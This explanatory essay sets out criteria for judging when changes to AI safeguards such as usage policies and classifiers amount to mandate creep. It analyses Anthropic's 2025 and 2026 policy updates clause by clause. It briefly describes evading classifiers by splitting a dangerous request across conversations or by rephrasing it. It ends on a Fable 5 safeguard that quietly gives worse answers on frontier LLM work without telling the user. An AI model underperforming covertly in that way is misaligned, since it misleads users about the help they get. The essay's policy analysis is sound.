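# How to tell a justified update of an AI safeguard from mandate creep

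## What an AI safeguard is for, and when its job has grown

An AI safeguard is a rule, a classifier, a trained model behaviour or an enforcement step that a developer uses to prevent a specified harm from the use of an AI system. For example, a chatbot may decline to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, or an online service may close a scammer's account. Safeguards have to change because models gain abilities, people find new ways to misuse them, and developers learn that a rule blocks far more than it should. Most changes are maintenance, but some give the safeguard a larger job than anyone decided it should have. Anyone who proposes, approves or judges a change needs to know where to find the safeguard's rules and what its job includes.

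### Where a safeguard's rules live

The safeguard policy is the set of written or trained instructions that determine what a safeguard acts on and what it then does. These instructions are rarely all in one document. For a commercial chatbot, they are usually spread across four layers, and the developer can revise one layer without changing the others.

The usage policy, which tells customers what they may not do with the product, is the layer the public knows best. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for its Claude models bans weapons development, the sexual exploitation of children, fraud, spam and much else. It also attaches conditions to some permitted uses. For instance, if Claude recommends a medical treatment or refusing a loan, a qualified person has to review the recommendation before anyone acts on it.

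A behaviour specification describes how the model should act, and the developer trains the model on it. Published examples include OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A safeguard in this layer needs no separate filter because training has made the model itself likely to decline certain requests.

Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check the main model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revised one for Claude Fable 5, a model on general release. Staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block and allow. (Anthropic also calls these rules a constitution, but they are separate from Claude's constitution.) They then produced training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still flagged harmful requests. New labelling rules can change what a biology student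 can ask even if the wording of the usage policy's clause on biological weapons stays the same.

Enforcement is the response once a safeguard has caught something. The simplest form is a refusal. On Fable 5 the usual outcome is a fallback, where the system passes the request to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and the conversation stays with that model until the user switches back. Anthropic may also warn users, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close their accounts, and it reports child sexual abuse material to the authorities. It also charges users for requests that its biology classifier blocks before any answer appears, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

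Anthropic notes that a block by its classifiers does not by itself mean that the user broke the usage policy, so the classifiers catch some conduct that the policy permits. The same model can also have different sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two configurations, with Fable having additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

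### The four parts of a mandate

A safeguard's mandate is the job its developer gave it. It has four parts: the harm to prevent, the protected interest (whose safety, or which good, it protects), the conduct it acts on, and the action it may take. The baseline mandate is the version the developer first authorised or last openly re-authorised, and reviewers compare later changes against it. A classifier meant to prevent help with biological weapons is a convenient example because its purpose is easy to state.

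| Part of the mandate | In a classifier against biological weapons | A change that would enlarge it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Catastrophe caused by a biological weapon | Adding false claims about vaccines |
| Protected interest | The public at large | Adding the developer's commercial position |
| Conduct | Seeking help to make or enhance a dangerous agent | Adding questions about the history of weapons programmes |
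| Permitted action | Passing the request to a weaker model | Adding a report to the police |

A change in any one row enlarges the job, even if the other three stay the same. For example, extending police reports to cover biology requests would enlarge it even if the classifier flagged the same requests as before.

Real mandates are less tidy than the table, and the protected interest is often the vaguest part. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) aimed to "help our users stay safe" and to ensure responsible use. The current wording aims to prevent "real-world harm" and names no beneficiary. The newer phrase probably fits the rules better, since a ban on scams or on sabotaging a water plant mostly protects people who are not users. But it excludes very little, so a reviewer with only that phrase as a baseline would struggle to call any new rule an expansion. The stated aim is also an imperfect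 match for the rules on Fable 5, where the classifiers cover offensive cybersecurity, biology, attempts to copy the model through its outputs, and a narrow set of tasks in frontier language-model development. Anthropic justifies these safeguards to users by citing the danger of cyberattacks and bioweapons, which explains the first two areas much better than the others.

Conduct is also difficult because much biology is dual-use, meaning that the same work can serve a cure or a weapon. Anthropic's example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Because the classifier could not yet separate such cases reliably, the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would produce many false positives (legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks, downgrades or reports). The mandate was still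 to stop misuse, and the blocked questions about lab results and symptoms fell into a safety margin around it. When Anthropic narrowed that margin in August 2026, biology fallbacks dropped by about 85% in its own testing. The safeguard still targeted the same harm, protected the same public and took the same action, so this large policy update did not enlarge the mandate. But if a developer kept such a margin long after its classifier could tell the cases apart, blocking harmless biology would in effect have become part of the safeguard's job.

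### Mandate creep and three neighbouring terms

Mandate creep is the expansion of a safeguard beyond its baseline mandate without an open decision to give it the larger job. An update that stays within the baseline is not creep, even if it annoys users, and neither is an expansion that the developer announces and defends as one. For example, the version of Anthropic's usage policy that takes effect on 12 November 2026 openly expands what the policy protects to include the company's own models, by forbidding "sustained and needless" cruelty towards them. Anthropic announced the rule in advance, so people can dispute whether it is wise, though Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* reports that the company has not published a comprehensive definition of abusive behaviour.

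Mandate creep most closely resembles function creep, a term from the study of surveillance and technology regulation. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, uses the term for a change in what a data-processing system is properly meant to do that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. Koops argues that it differs from innovation because nobody sufficiently acknowledges the change as a transformation that calls for discussion. The AI Now Institute gives the example of an employer that takes a system for controlling access to company grounds and uses it to track attendance. Mandate creep also lacks this acknowledgement, but it concerns a protective job and must be measured against a baseline. If a developer mined its biology classifier's records for sales leads, that would be function creep but not mandate creep, because the safeguard would still block the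 same requests.

The term "scope creep" comes from project management. Designing Buildings' *Scope creep*, an entry in a construction industry reference work, distinguishes a controlled, documented "change of scope" from uncontrolled change, which may start with only a client's verbal request for extra work. The same distinction applies to safeguards, but the harm falls on different people. A building contractor may end up doing unpaid work, whereas a safeguard's extra work mostly harms users by blocking their legitimate requests.

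Concept creep concerns the meanings of words. *Concept Creep* (Haslam, 2016) argued that psychology's concepts of harm had spread horizontally to new kinds of phenomena and vertically to milder ones. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) illustrates this with bullying, which in the 1970s meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. The word's meaning then spread horizontally to adults at work and conduct online, and vertically to acts that were unrepeated or unintentional. *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* points out that a shift that drops milder cases counts as contraction on Haslam's definition. Likewise, a safeguard whose mandate shrinks has not crept, though it may fail the people it protects.

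Concept creep can cause mandate creep without any edit to a safeguard's text. If a rule forbids "harassment" and the people who label training examples come to read that word more broadly, the classifier will block more under the same rule. Haslam suggested that a decline in serious violence may have led people to apply old concepts to milder threats, and in experiments on judgement, people similarly widened their categories when clear cases became rare. Written criteria may limit this widening somewhat. Haslam and colleagues report a meta-analysis that found no general loosening of the criteria in psychiatry's diagnostic manual between the 1980 and 2013 editions, although some diagnoses, including attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, did expand.

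### The word "safety"

The meaning of "safety", the word used to justify most safeguards, has been changing. Fearnley and Habli (2025) apply Haslam's scheme to it in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society. Their baseline comes from safety science, the engineering discipline whose definition underlies industrial standards for electronics and cars. Under that definition, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, and "harm to health" has mostly meant death, bodily injury and severe psychological damage.

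Compared with that baseline, they find horizontal creep towards systemic injustice, such as discriminatory hiring algorithms or the erosion of democratic institutions, and towards existential risk from future AI. They find vertical creep in growing attention to users' moods and emotional wellbeing. They attribute much of this to the technology. Older engineered systems followed fixed rules in closed settings, whereas a chatbot can hold intimate conversations with vulnerable people at enormous scale.

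Fearnley and Habli leave open whether the expansion is progress or regress. They say it brings fuller risk assessment and more pressure on developers to specify which harms they mean, but also factional disputes and an overloaded term. They quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine the US workplace-safety agency also taking charge of discrimination and of keeping laid-off workers in their jobs.

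They draw on selected policy documents and papers and do not measure how usage changed over time. They also acknowledge in a note that they compare safety in general with AI safety in particular, so part of the difference may be between two professional communities, rather than between an earlier and a later meaning of the word. Even so, their examples show why it is risky to describe a safeguard simply as being "for safety", because its mandate then grows whenever the meaning of "safety" broadens.

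### Why a safeguard can be neither frozen nor freely revisable

Never changing a safeguard would prevent mandate creep, but the safeguard would miss harms that nobody foresaw when it was written, much as a school rule built on the 1970s definition of bullying would miss abuse sent by phone. Anthropic's policy now forbids customers from seeding the web with disguised sources to manipulate AI systems' answers, a practice that had little point before people got answers from such systems. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) ties that year's revision to the products' growing capabilities and changing use. Freezing a safeguard also preserves its mistakes. Fable 5, for example, would still be handing ordinary questions about blood tests to a weaker model.

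Unlimited freedom to revise a safeguard fails differently, because nearly any restriction prevents something that somebody can describe as a harm. With new labels and retraining, a developer could turn a classifier for dangerous biology into one that finds criticism of a government or praise for a competitor. Anthropic forbids its customers to use Claude to identify content for a government to censor, so the possibility is not remote. Fearnley and Habli reject both extremes in defining safety. They argue that the term loses its practical meaning if everything is a safety issue, but that a strictly traditional definition may overlook real damage from advanced AI.

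### Five criteria, and what kind of question each one answers

Five criteria help a reviewer to judge changes between those extremes:

- A harm rationale states the harm, how it comes about, the evidence for it, and why the existing rule does not cover it.
- A change log is a dated public record of what changed between versions of a policy.
- Notice means telling the people whom a change affects, early enough for them to adjust or object.
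- Independent sign-off is approval by someone who neither wrote the change nor gains from it, and who can refuse it.
- Reversibility is how far the developer can undo a change and its effects, both technically and institutionally.

The change log, notice, sign-off and reversibility are procedural requirements, covering how the developer made the change and whether it can be undone. Only the harm rationale concerns the content of the change, because it has to connect the change to the harm the safeguard exists to prevent and the people it exists to protect. Writing down a rationale is also a procedural step, but a developer can complete it even if the argument is bad.

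Suppose a developer extends its biological-weapons classifier to block questions about a rival's drug-design software. It logs the change, gives a month's notice, obtains approval from an outside panel and keeps the old version ready to restore. The procedure is faultless, but the change has nothing to do with biological weapons. It is mandate creep if the panel approved it as a routine update, but not if the panel openly decided to give the classifier a second job. In that case, the developer has to justify the new job separately, because the reasons for stopping weapons don't apply to it.

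Suppose an engineer discovers that a new phrasing gets past the classifier and elicits instructions for making a pathogen more transmissible. She blocks the phrasing at once, tells nobody and records nothing. She has failed every procedural criterion that depends on her, but the change is still within the safeguard's mandate. The sensible response is to keep the block in place while someone else reviews and logs it.

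## Establishing the original mandate and classifying the change

Two reviewers can disagree about whether a change is mandate creep simply because they compared it with different baselines. So before weighing the evidence, a reviewer writes down what the safeguard was originally for, then classifies how the change departs from that purpose.

### Recovering the baseline

The place to start with a usage policy is its archive of past versions. Anthropic links each version of its policy to the previous one, going back at least to its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023). Launch posts can add the purpose behind the rules. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), for example, introduces them as policies that protect users and ensure responsible use, which shows whose safety the company had in mind. Developers rarely publish a classifier's rules in full, so the best public record of what it covers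 is often the system card, the technical report issued with a model.

A reviewer should read policies and launch posts together, because policies seldom explain their prohibitions and launch posts explain only the changes that the developer chose to mention.

The baseline can also differ between clauses of the same policy. If a developer announces a new election rule and rewords its weapons rule without saying so, it has openly re-authorised only the election rule. The baseline for the weapons rule should then be the last wording that the developer presented as a decision.

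Some safeguards never had a written purpose, especially classifiers and trained behaviours that engineers added in a hurry. The reviewer has to reconstruct one from the earliest rules, the first labelled examples, the incident that prompted the safeguard and the early records of what it blocked. The reconstruction should be the narrowest purpose that explains nearly all of this evidence. Someone with authority over the safeguard should then openly confirm or correct it, and the result becomes the baseline. Until then, any change that depends on a disputed part of the reconstruction needs its own decision.

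A reviewer who uses the safeguard's current behaviour as the baseline, instead of its original mandate, would approve any creep that had already happened. The reviewer's own idea of what a sensible safeguard would do is no better as a baseline, because that is a new mandate.

### How broadly to state the purpose

Suppose a developer proposes a rule against arming drones, and the baseline is the weapons clause in Anthropic's 2024 policy, which banned producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing weapons. If the clause's purpose was to prevent real-world harm, the drone rule fits, but so would a ban on salty recipes or on advice about quitting a steady job, because either can lead to some harm. If its purpose was to stop only the five listed activities, using Claude to steer an armed drone towards its target may fall outside it. The drone rule would then look like creep, even though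 it prevents the same deaths.

The text that states a safeguard's original purpose can be read broadly enough to cover any addition or narrowly enough to exclude any adaptation, so supporters and opponents of a change can both cite it. Regulators of medical devices face a version of this problem of generality when they decide whether a modified device still has its original intended use.

A workable purpose for the weapons clause would be to stop people from using Claude to make or use weapons that kill or injure. This names the harm, the people at risk and the way the harm comes about. It accounts for nearly all of the original rule and excludes some plausible proposals, such as a ban on questions about military history. A purpose that excludes no such proposal is too broad to use. Settling the wording before anyone looks closely at the proposed change also helps, because it's otherwise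 easy to pick the wording that gives the preferred answer.

### Borrowing the compatibility test from data protection law

European law addresses a similar problem with personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must collect personal data for specified and explicit purposes. It may later process the data for a different purpose, but not one incompatible with the originals. Where neither consent nor a specific law covers the new use, Article 6(4) requires the organisation to assess compatibility using at least five listed factors. Each has a rough equivalent for safeguards.

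| Factor in Article 6(4) | Equivalent question about a safeguard |
|---|---|
| Any link between the original and the new purpose | Does the new rule prevent the original harm? |
| The context of collection, particularly the relationship between the people concerned and the organisation | Would users who knew the original policy expect this rule? |
| The nature of the data, particularly sensitive categories | Does the rule affect sensitive activity, such as medical questions or political speech? |
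| Possible consequences for the people concerned | What does the rule cost the users it stops, and what would its absence cost possible victims? |
| Appropriate safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation | Do exemptions and appeals protect legitimate requests? |

The test is useful because the reviewer only has to judge how closely two purposes are connected, not find one phrase that covers both. An organisation that wants to use data for an incompatible purpose needs a separate justification, such as consent. Similarly, a developer whose change fails the equivalent test needs a new decision about the mandate.

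The GDPR test fits safeguards poorly in two other respects. Its factors cover only one group, the people whose data the organisation holds. A safeguard usually burdens its users to protect somebody else, which is why the fourth question in the table has two halves. The test also assumes a specified purpose, so it cannot repair a baseline that is missing or is as empty as "real-world harm", which was just as unhelpful for the drones.

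A more serious problem is that Article 6(4) assigns no weights to its factors, so mild consequences and generous exemptions could make up for a weak link between the purposes. That may be reasonable for data, where the main worry is what happens to the person concerned. But adding a rule unrelated to the original harm changes a safeguard's purpose, even if the rule has mild consequences and generous exemptions. A reviewer who borrows the test should therefore treat the link as a requirement and use the other factors to judge changes that meet it.

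### Seven classes of change

Once the reviewer has a baseline, they can classify the change. The examples below again use a classifier that sends requests for help with biological weapons to a weaker model.

| Class | Example | Fresh decision about the mandate? |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Naming a pathogen that the rules already covered as a "dangerous agent" | No |
| New route to the same harm | Catching a dangerous request that a user has split across several conversations | No |
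| Changed sensitivity | Blocking requests on weaker signs of danger | Only if the wider margin becomes a lasting ban on harmless conduct |
| New harm | Blocking instructions for making recreational drugs | Yes |
| New protected interest | Blocking painful experiments to protect laboratory animals | Yes |
| New beneficiary | Exempting only those researchers who buy the developer's premium plan | Yes |
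| New action | Suspending the user's account | Yes |

A beneficiary, as distinct from a protected interest, is anyone who gains from how the safeguard works, whether or not the developer mentions them. In the premium-plan example, the safeguard still officially protects the public from weapons, but the developer now earns money from the exemption. A reviewer won't find that in the statement of purpose, so they have to ask who gains.

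Developers have an incentive to call a change a clarification, because clarifications attract the least scrutiny. But if the new text forbids a request that the old text permitted, or the reverse, the change did more than clarify. Google says in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that its revision introduces no new policies and leaves enforcement unchanged. Yet the revision adds exceptions for some educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses that might otherwise break the rules. Going by the text alone, a film scholar may now have permission that she lacked before. Google's description is accurate only if its staff were already making those exceptions.

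A change can also narrow a safeguard by dropping a harm, a protected interest or a forbidden activity. This is not mandate creep, but the reviewer should still record who loses protection. If one clause contains several changes, the reviewer should classify each one separately, because a developer can easily place a new harm in the middle of a list of clarifications.

### The August 2025 update as a baseline

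Anthropic's usage policy is a good practice case because the company revises it about once a year and explains the changes each time. To judge the version that takes effect in November 2026, a reviewer first has to know what Anthropic openly decided in the previous revision, announced on 15 August 2025.

The main addition in 2025 was a section on attacks against computers and networks. The 2024 text already banned unauthorised access and malware, so the new section mostly covered new ways of causing the same harm. Anthropic justified it by saying that coding agents can carry out long tasks with little supervision, which could make such attacks easier to scale. The same update loosened the political rules. Anthropic had banned all campaign and lobbying content, and users complained that this got in the way of policy research and civic education. The new rules covered only deception, disruption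 and the targeting of voters.

Anthropic also changed the weapons clause, but its post does not mention the change. *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape*, a news report from the time, identified it by comparing the two policies. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, from a service that tracks companies' terms, preserves the later wording, which names biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and high-yield explosives. All of these already counted as weapons under the 2024 clause, so naming them was clarification. However, the later wording also drops "market" and "distribute", which apparently lets a lawful gun shop use Claude to write its advertisements.

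Neither edit enlarged the mandate. Still, Anthropic never presented the 2025 weapons wording as a decision, so the 2024 clause is the safer baseline for judging the next revision. Anthropic did publish the whole policy, but customers would have had to compare versions line by line to notice the change.

### The October 2026 update, clause by clause

Anthropic announced the next version of its Usage Policy on 8 October 2026, to take effect on 12 November. The company says in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that most changes clarify existing rules, partly by adding examples for the longer and more independent work Claude now does. Anthropic also said that several changes formalise rules it was already applying, according to Infobae's *Anthropic prohíbe el maltrato a Claude* (2026).

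If the old text already covered the conduct, the new wording is a clarification. If only the enforcement staff treated the conduct as covered, the safeguard had already expanded beyond its text, and the new wording approves that expansion after the fact. A reviewer who is told that a rule reflects existing practice should ask when the practice began and who decided on it. Either way, the new wording matters to customers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, warns product teams that a client or their own lawyers can now cite the explicit text against them.

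The new section on deceptive campaigns is mostly clarification. Anthropic says it already prohibited networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites, but the restrictions were scattered across four sections. The 2024 text supports this, since it banned fake personas, fake reviews and misleading media. The rule against seeding the web with disguised sources to influence AI systems' answers covers a new way to carry out the same deception. The audience is still the person who reads the answer, even though the false material passes through an AI system first.

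#### Weapons

The new clause covers software and components for operating weapons, including targeting and fire control, and explicitly includes arming drones and other unmanned vehicles. Arming a drone means designing or modifying a weapon, which the 2024 clause already forbade, so naming it is a clarification. The ban on software for operating weapons goes further, because the 2024 list covered making and supplying weapons but not firing them. Such software is a new way to cause the same deaths and injuries, so banning it needs no new decision.

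A smaller edit deserves more attention. The clause used to cover systems designed to cause "harm to or loss of human life", and it now covers systems designed to deliver "lethal or destructive force". An interceptor built to shoot down unmanned drones destroys machines and may never endanger a person. The old wording arguably allowed it, although a strict reader could have called it a weapon anyway. The new wording makes it much harder to argue that the interceptor is allowed. If Anthropic meant to protect property as well as people, that is a new protected interest for this clause, and the company should say so.

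#### Surveillance and government customers

In 2024, Anthropic banned tracking a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent. Its November 2026 policy adds people's property, online activities and associations, and covers the analysis of data already collected. It also bans building or improving surveillance tools and using Claude to suggest whom the police should investigate or charge. Tracking someone's car is a way of tracking its owner, and old phone records can reveal as much as a live feed, so these additions cover new routes to the same loss of privacy and liberty. The ban on tools has a similar explanation, because Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists commercial spyware vendors among the groups that misused Claude.

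The section has also become looser in one respect, so the change as a whole is not simply a tightening or a clarification. In 2024, Anthropic banned every official law-enforcement use except back-office work and certain analysis, such as locating missing persons. The 2026 text bans particular police activities and any application that violates people's liberties or rights. Helping a police engineer calculate a car's speed from its skid marks probably fell outside the 2024 exceptions, but is probably allowed now.

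Government customers may have a different baseline. The policy allows Anthropic to agree to contracts that tailor the restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judges the remaining protections adequate. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) gives the example of foreign intelligence analysis for carefully selected agencies. It says the other restrictions remain, including those on weapons, censorship and domestic surveillance. It also limits the arrangement to models at AI Safety Level 2 in the company's scheme for grading risk. Anthropic says it considers factors including an agency's legal powers and how much independent and democratic oversight it has.

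The usage policy contains neither the example nor the limit on models. The assurance about other restrictions also follows the words "for example", so it is unclear whether it describes every contract or only the kind in the example. Such an exception narrows the safeguard, so it cannot be creep, but it removes protection from people under surveillance, who are not parties to the contract. An outside reviewer cannot establish the baseline for a customer with such an exception from public documents, and should say so.

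#### Voter targeting

Anthropic has removed its blanket ban on personalised voter and campaign targeting. Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026) explains that the ban could have blocked harmless work, such as translating voter guides or sending ballot cure notices, which tell voters how to fix a defect in a ballot they have returned. Engadget describes the company as tightening its election policy, but this change loosens the rules on targeting. The policy's election section now concentrates on deception, impersonation and voter suppression.

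This is a contraction, so the question is what protection voters lose. Business Today (2026) notes that deceptive targeting and the misuse of personal data remain prohibited. Honest but highly personal persuasion does not appear to be. The change may also weaken a clause in the privacy section, which a reviewer who read only the election section would miss. That clause forbids building profiles of people for sale without their agreement, but only "in furtherance of" a use that the policy prohibits. Honest targeting is no longer such a use, so a broker who sells voter profiles to a truthful campaign may fall outside that clause. The separate ban on monitoring people's online activities without consent might still cover some of this trade.

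#### Physical equipment and high-risk decisions

The controls on physical equipment are the clearest enlargement of the mandate apart from the rule on cruelty. They apply when hardware acts on Claude's outputs without human approval and could injure somebody, for example by driving a vehicle, moving an industrial press or adjusting a drug dose. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must go into a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services, and something other than the model must enforce limits on variables such as speed or dose. Household devices that can cause nothing worse than discomfort are exempt.

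A drug pump could pass as a new route to an old harm, because the policy already required a professional to review medical advice, and a wrong dose hurts the patient whether a doctor or a pump delivers it. A robot arm that crushes a worker is harder to fit into rules that dealt with advice, decisions and published content, so accidental injury by machinery is better classed as a new harm. A new harm calls for a fresh decision, and Anthropic appears to have made one, since it says in its post that it has added controls for autonomous physical actions. This part of the update is therefore an open expansion rather than creep.

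The other high-risk rules now cover less in some areas and more in others. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, points out that journalism is no longer on the high-risk list. In 2024, publishers needed a qualified professional to review articles that Claude generated automatically for publication. That specific requirement is gone. The list now explicitly includes decisions about workers' shifts, pay and performance. Anthropic had said in 2025 that the requirements applied to consumer-facing outputs, which do not include an employer's internal staff ratings. The change therefore looks like an expansion compared with the 2025 statement, but more like a return to the 2024 policy, which covered "other employment determinations".

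#### Platform rules and enforcement

The 2026 policy forbids reselling access to Claude through unauthorised services, including those that route requests through consumer subscriptions. The 2024 text had no such rule. The rule has a safety reason, because resale can give banned users a way back in, but it also protects Anthropic's revenue. The 2024 policy already benefited Anthropic by banning the unauthorised use of Claude's outputs to train other models, so Anthropic is not strictly a new class of beneficiary. The reviewer should still record the commercial gain and ask whether the safety reason would support the rule on its own.

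In 2024, Anthropic said it might restrict or end a user's access if it learned of a violation. Under the 2026 text, it may do so if it suspects one. This changes the sensitivity of the enforcement layer and affects every clause. The new wording may simply describe how automated detection works, since a detector produces suspicions and rarely proof. But even if the rules stayed the same, more innocent users could lose access, and readers could not tell why from the individual prohibitions.

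### The ban on cruelty towards models

The new policy forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) quotes Anthropic as limiting this to extreme cases in which users repeatedly act cruelly with no discernible purpose. The rule does not cover ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, or testing and research on models.

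The penalty is usually mild. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that Anthropic told users Claude's ability to end a conversation would remain the "primary enforcement mechanism". Anthropic introduced it in August 2025 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Infobae, those models may end a conversation only after several failed attempts to redirect it, or at the user's request, and should not do so if somebody may be at imminent risk of harm. The user can immediately open a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

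The argument for calling the rule creep starts from its lack of a clear link to the original purpose. Neither the 2024 aim of keeping users safe nor the current aim of preventing real-world harm clearly covers it, because Anthropic has not established that cruelty to a model harms anyone. Hindustan Times recalls that when Anthropic introduced the ability for models to end conversations, it said it was "highly uncertain" about their moral status, meaning whether their interests matter in their own right, and was looking for low-cost measures in case they do. The rule therefore fails the first factor of the compatibility test, however mild its consequences. The current statement of purpose does not mention models either, and Anthropic put the new rule at the end of a list that otherwise mostly protects people. On this view, Anthropic announced the rule openly but never said it was expanding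 the policy's purpose. It could later cite this rule as precedent for another one protecting models, without anyone having decided that a usage policy should protect models at all.

The range of possible responses has also grown. In 2025 Claude could end a conversation. Under the 2026 policy, cruelty is a violation like any other, so Anthropic may also suspend an account on suspicion. The company has said what its primary response will be, but it may still use others.

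Engadget quotes the journalist Kat Tenbarge, who sees the rule as proof that technology companies will moderate violence against AI before violence against women and minorities. This misdescribes the policy, because the same section already bans harassment and non-consensual intimate imagery. Her objection is stronger if it concerns enforcement, since a new rule can take staff and attention away from the existing ones. Hindustan Times suggests that AI companies could escape legal liability if the law came to treat their models as conscious. Anthropic would then benefit, but the clause does not change who is liable, and the article offers no evidence that this was the motive.

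On the other hand, a change is creep only if nobody openly decided on it, and Anthropic announced this rule five weeks in advance, called it an addition and said what it would not cover. Journalists noticed it at once and argued about it, and it made headlines in several countries, so it's hard to call the change imperceptible. The policy was also never only about users. The 2024 version already covered non-human interests by forbidding the promotion of violence against animals, although far fewer people doubt that animals can suffer.

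The second argument is stronger because it rests on what Anthropic did, while the first rests largely on where it placed the wording. The ban is an openly authorised expansion that protects a new interest, not mandate creep. This classification does not justify protecting models, which Anthropic still has to do on separate grounds. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt about the classification by adding its models to the policy's statement of purpose. The ban would become mandate creep if, without another announcement, staff began applying it to rude users or to researchers who test models harshly, or if account suspensions became the normal response.

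## Testing the stated harm rationale

When a change adds a new harm or a new action, somebody has to decide on it openly. A reviewer needs the harm rationale to know what the decision should be. A sentence such as "this rule keeps people safe" is not enough, because nobody could check it.

### What an adequate rationale contains

The person who proposes a change should be able to answer six questions in writing:

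1. What is the harm, and who suffers it?
2. How would use of the AI system lead to that harm?
3. What is the evidence that this happens, or soon could?
4. Why do the current rules miss it?
5. How much legitimate use will the change block?
6. What finding would show that the change was a mistake?

Suppose a developer wants its classifier against biological weapons to read a user's last thirty conversations together instead of one at a time. The harm it wants to prevent is a deliberate outbreak among the public. Someone could cause one by splitting a dangerous procedure into innocent-looking steps, getting an answer to each in a separate conversation, and combining the answers. The evidence might be an exercise in which hired testers did this. The current rule misses the problem because the classifier reads each conversation separately. The change would mostly burden graduate students, whose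 questions over a month may cover many of the same steps. It would look like a mistake if staff reviewed the flagged accounts after three months and found only students, or if testers could still get the whole procedure by opening a second account.

The second question deserves the most attention, because a developer can cite a well-documented harm to justify a rule that does nothing to reduce it. Murder is common, for example, but banning the writing of crime novels would not reduce it. Answering the fourth question sometimes shows that the current rule already covers the conduct but staff aren't enforcing it, in which case a second rule adds little.

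The sixth question is easy to leave out, but without it the rationale is impossible to refute. Supporters can say that the danger was great if the new rule catches many people, and that the rule deterred everyone if it catches nobody. The developer avoids this by stating in advance which result would count against the rationale and the date when someone will check for it.

For a harm as bad as an outbreak, tests and near misses have to be enough evidence, because a safeguard added after the first case would come too late. But the proposer should say which kind of evidence they have, because two successful attempts by testers support a very different rule from a worry that someone might succeed.

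### How many false alarms a rare harm produces

The answer to the fifth question is often surprising, because even an accurate detector's alarms are usually wrong when the harm it looks for is rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 10 are harmful, and its detector catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it catches 9 harmful requests and flags about 1,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct.

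Improving the detector helps less than people might expect, unless the improvement is in the right place:

| Situation | Correct alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| The detector catches every harmful request | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| The detector wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 1,000 requests a day are harmful instead of 10 | 900 | 999 | 47% |

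If a developer reports only that its classifier "catches 90% of attacks", a reviewer still needs the false-positive rate and at least a rough estimate of how common the harm is. How common the harm is can be hard to know, because the classifier doesn't flag the harmful requests it misses, but staff can check a sample of the flagged requests by hand and report how many were harmful.

A detector that raises a thousand false alarms a day can still be worth using. Suppose the response is a fallback to a weaker model, which delays a legitimate user by about five minutes. The false alarms then waste some 30,000 hours of people's time a year. Suppose also that each correct alarm removes a one-in-a-million chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people. The detector raises about 3,300 correct alarms a year, so it prevents roughly three deaths a year on average. That is about 9,000 hours of mild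 inconvenience, spread over many people, for each life saved, which most people would accept.

The justification depends on both how severe the harm is and how mild the response is. If the same detector reported users to the police, it would do so over about 365,000 innocent requests a year. If it looked for rude limericks, even the mildest fallback would not be worth the trouble. A rationale therefore supports a particular action against a particular harm, and a developer who later adds a harsher action needs to redo the calculation.

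The result also depends on the one-in-a-million figure, which I made up for the example and a real developer might have to guess. At one in a billion, the result rises to about nine million hours per life. A large enough harm can make almost any rule look worthwhile if nobody asks how likely the causal path is.

False alarms also fall unevenly on users. If all 1,000 daily false alarms came from the same 5,000 biology students, each student would lose the better model about once every five days, while most other customers would notice nothing.

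### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and one of its safeguards soon became a public test of nearly every point above. The launch post described classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. All of these used the visible fallback, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the weaker model. Nathan Lambert's Interconnects article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the post's figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

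The launch post left out a fourth area, "frontier LLM development" (work on the most advanced large language models), which was covered in section 1.5 of the 319-page system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the release, preserves the original wording. Anthropic gave three examples: building pipelines for a model's first and largest stage of training, building infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and designing chips for machine learning. Fable would still answer such requests itself, but less well, and Anthropic would not tell the user.

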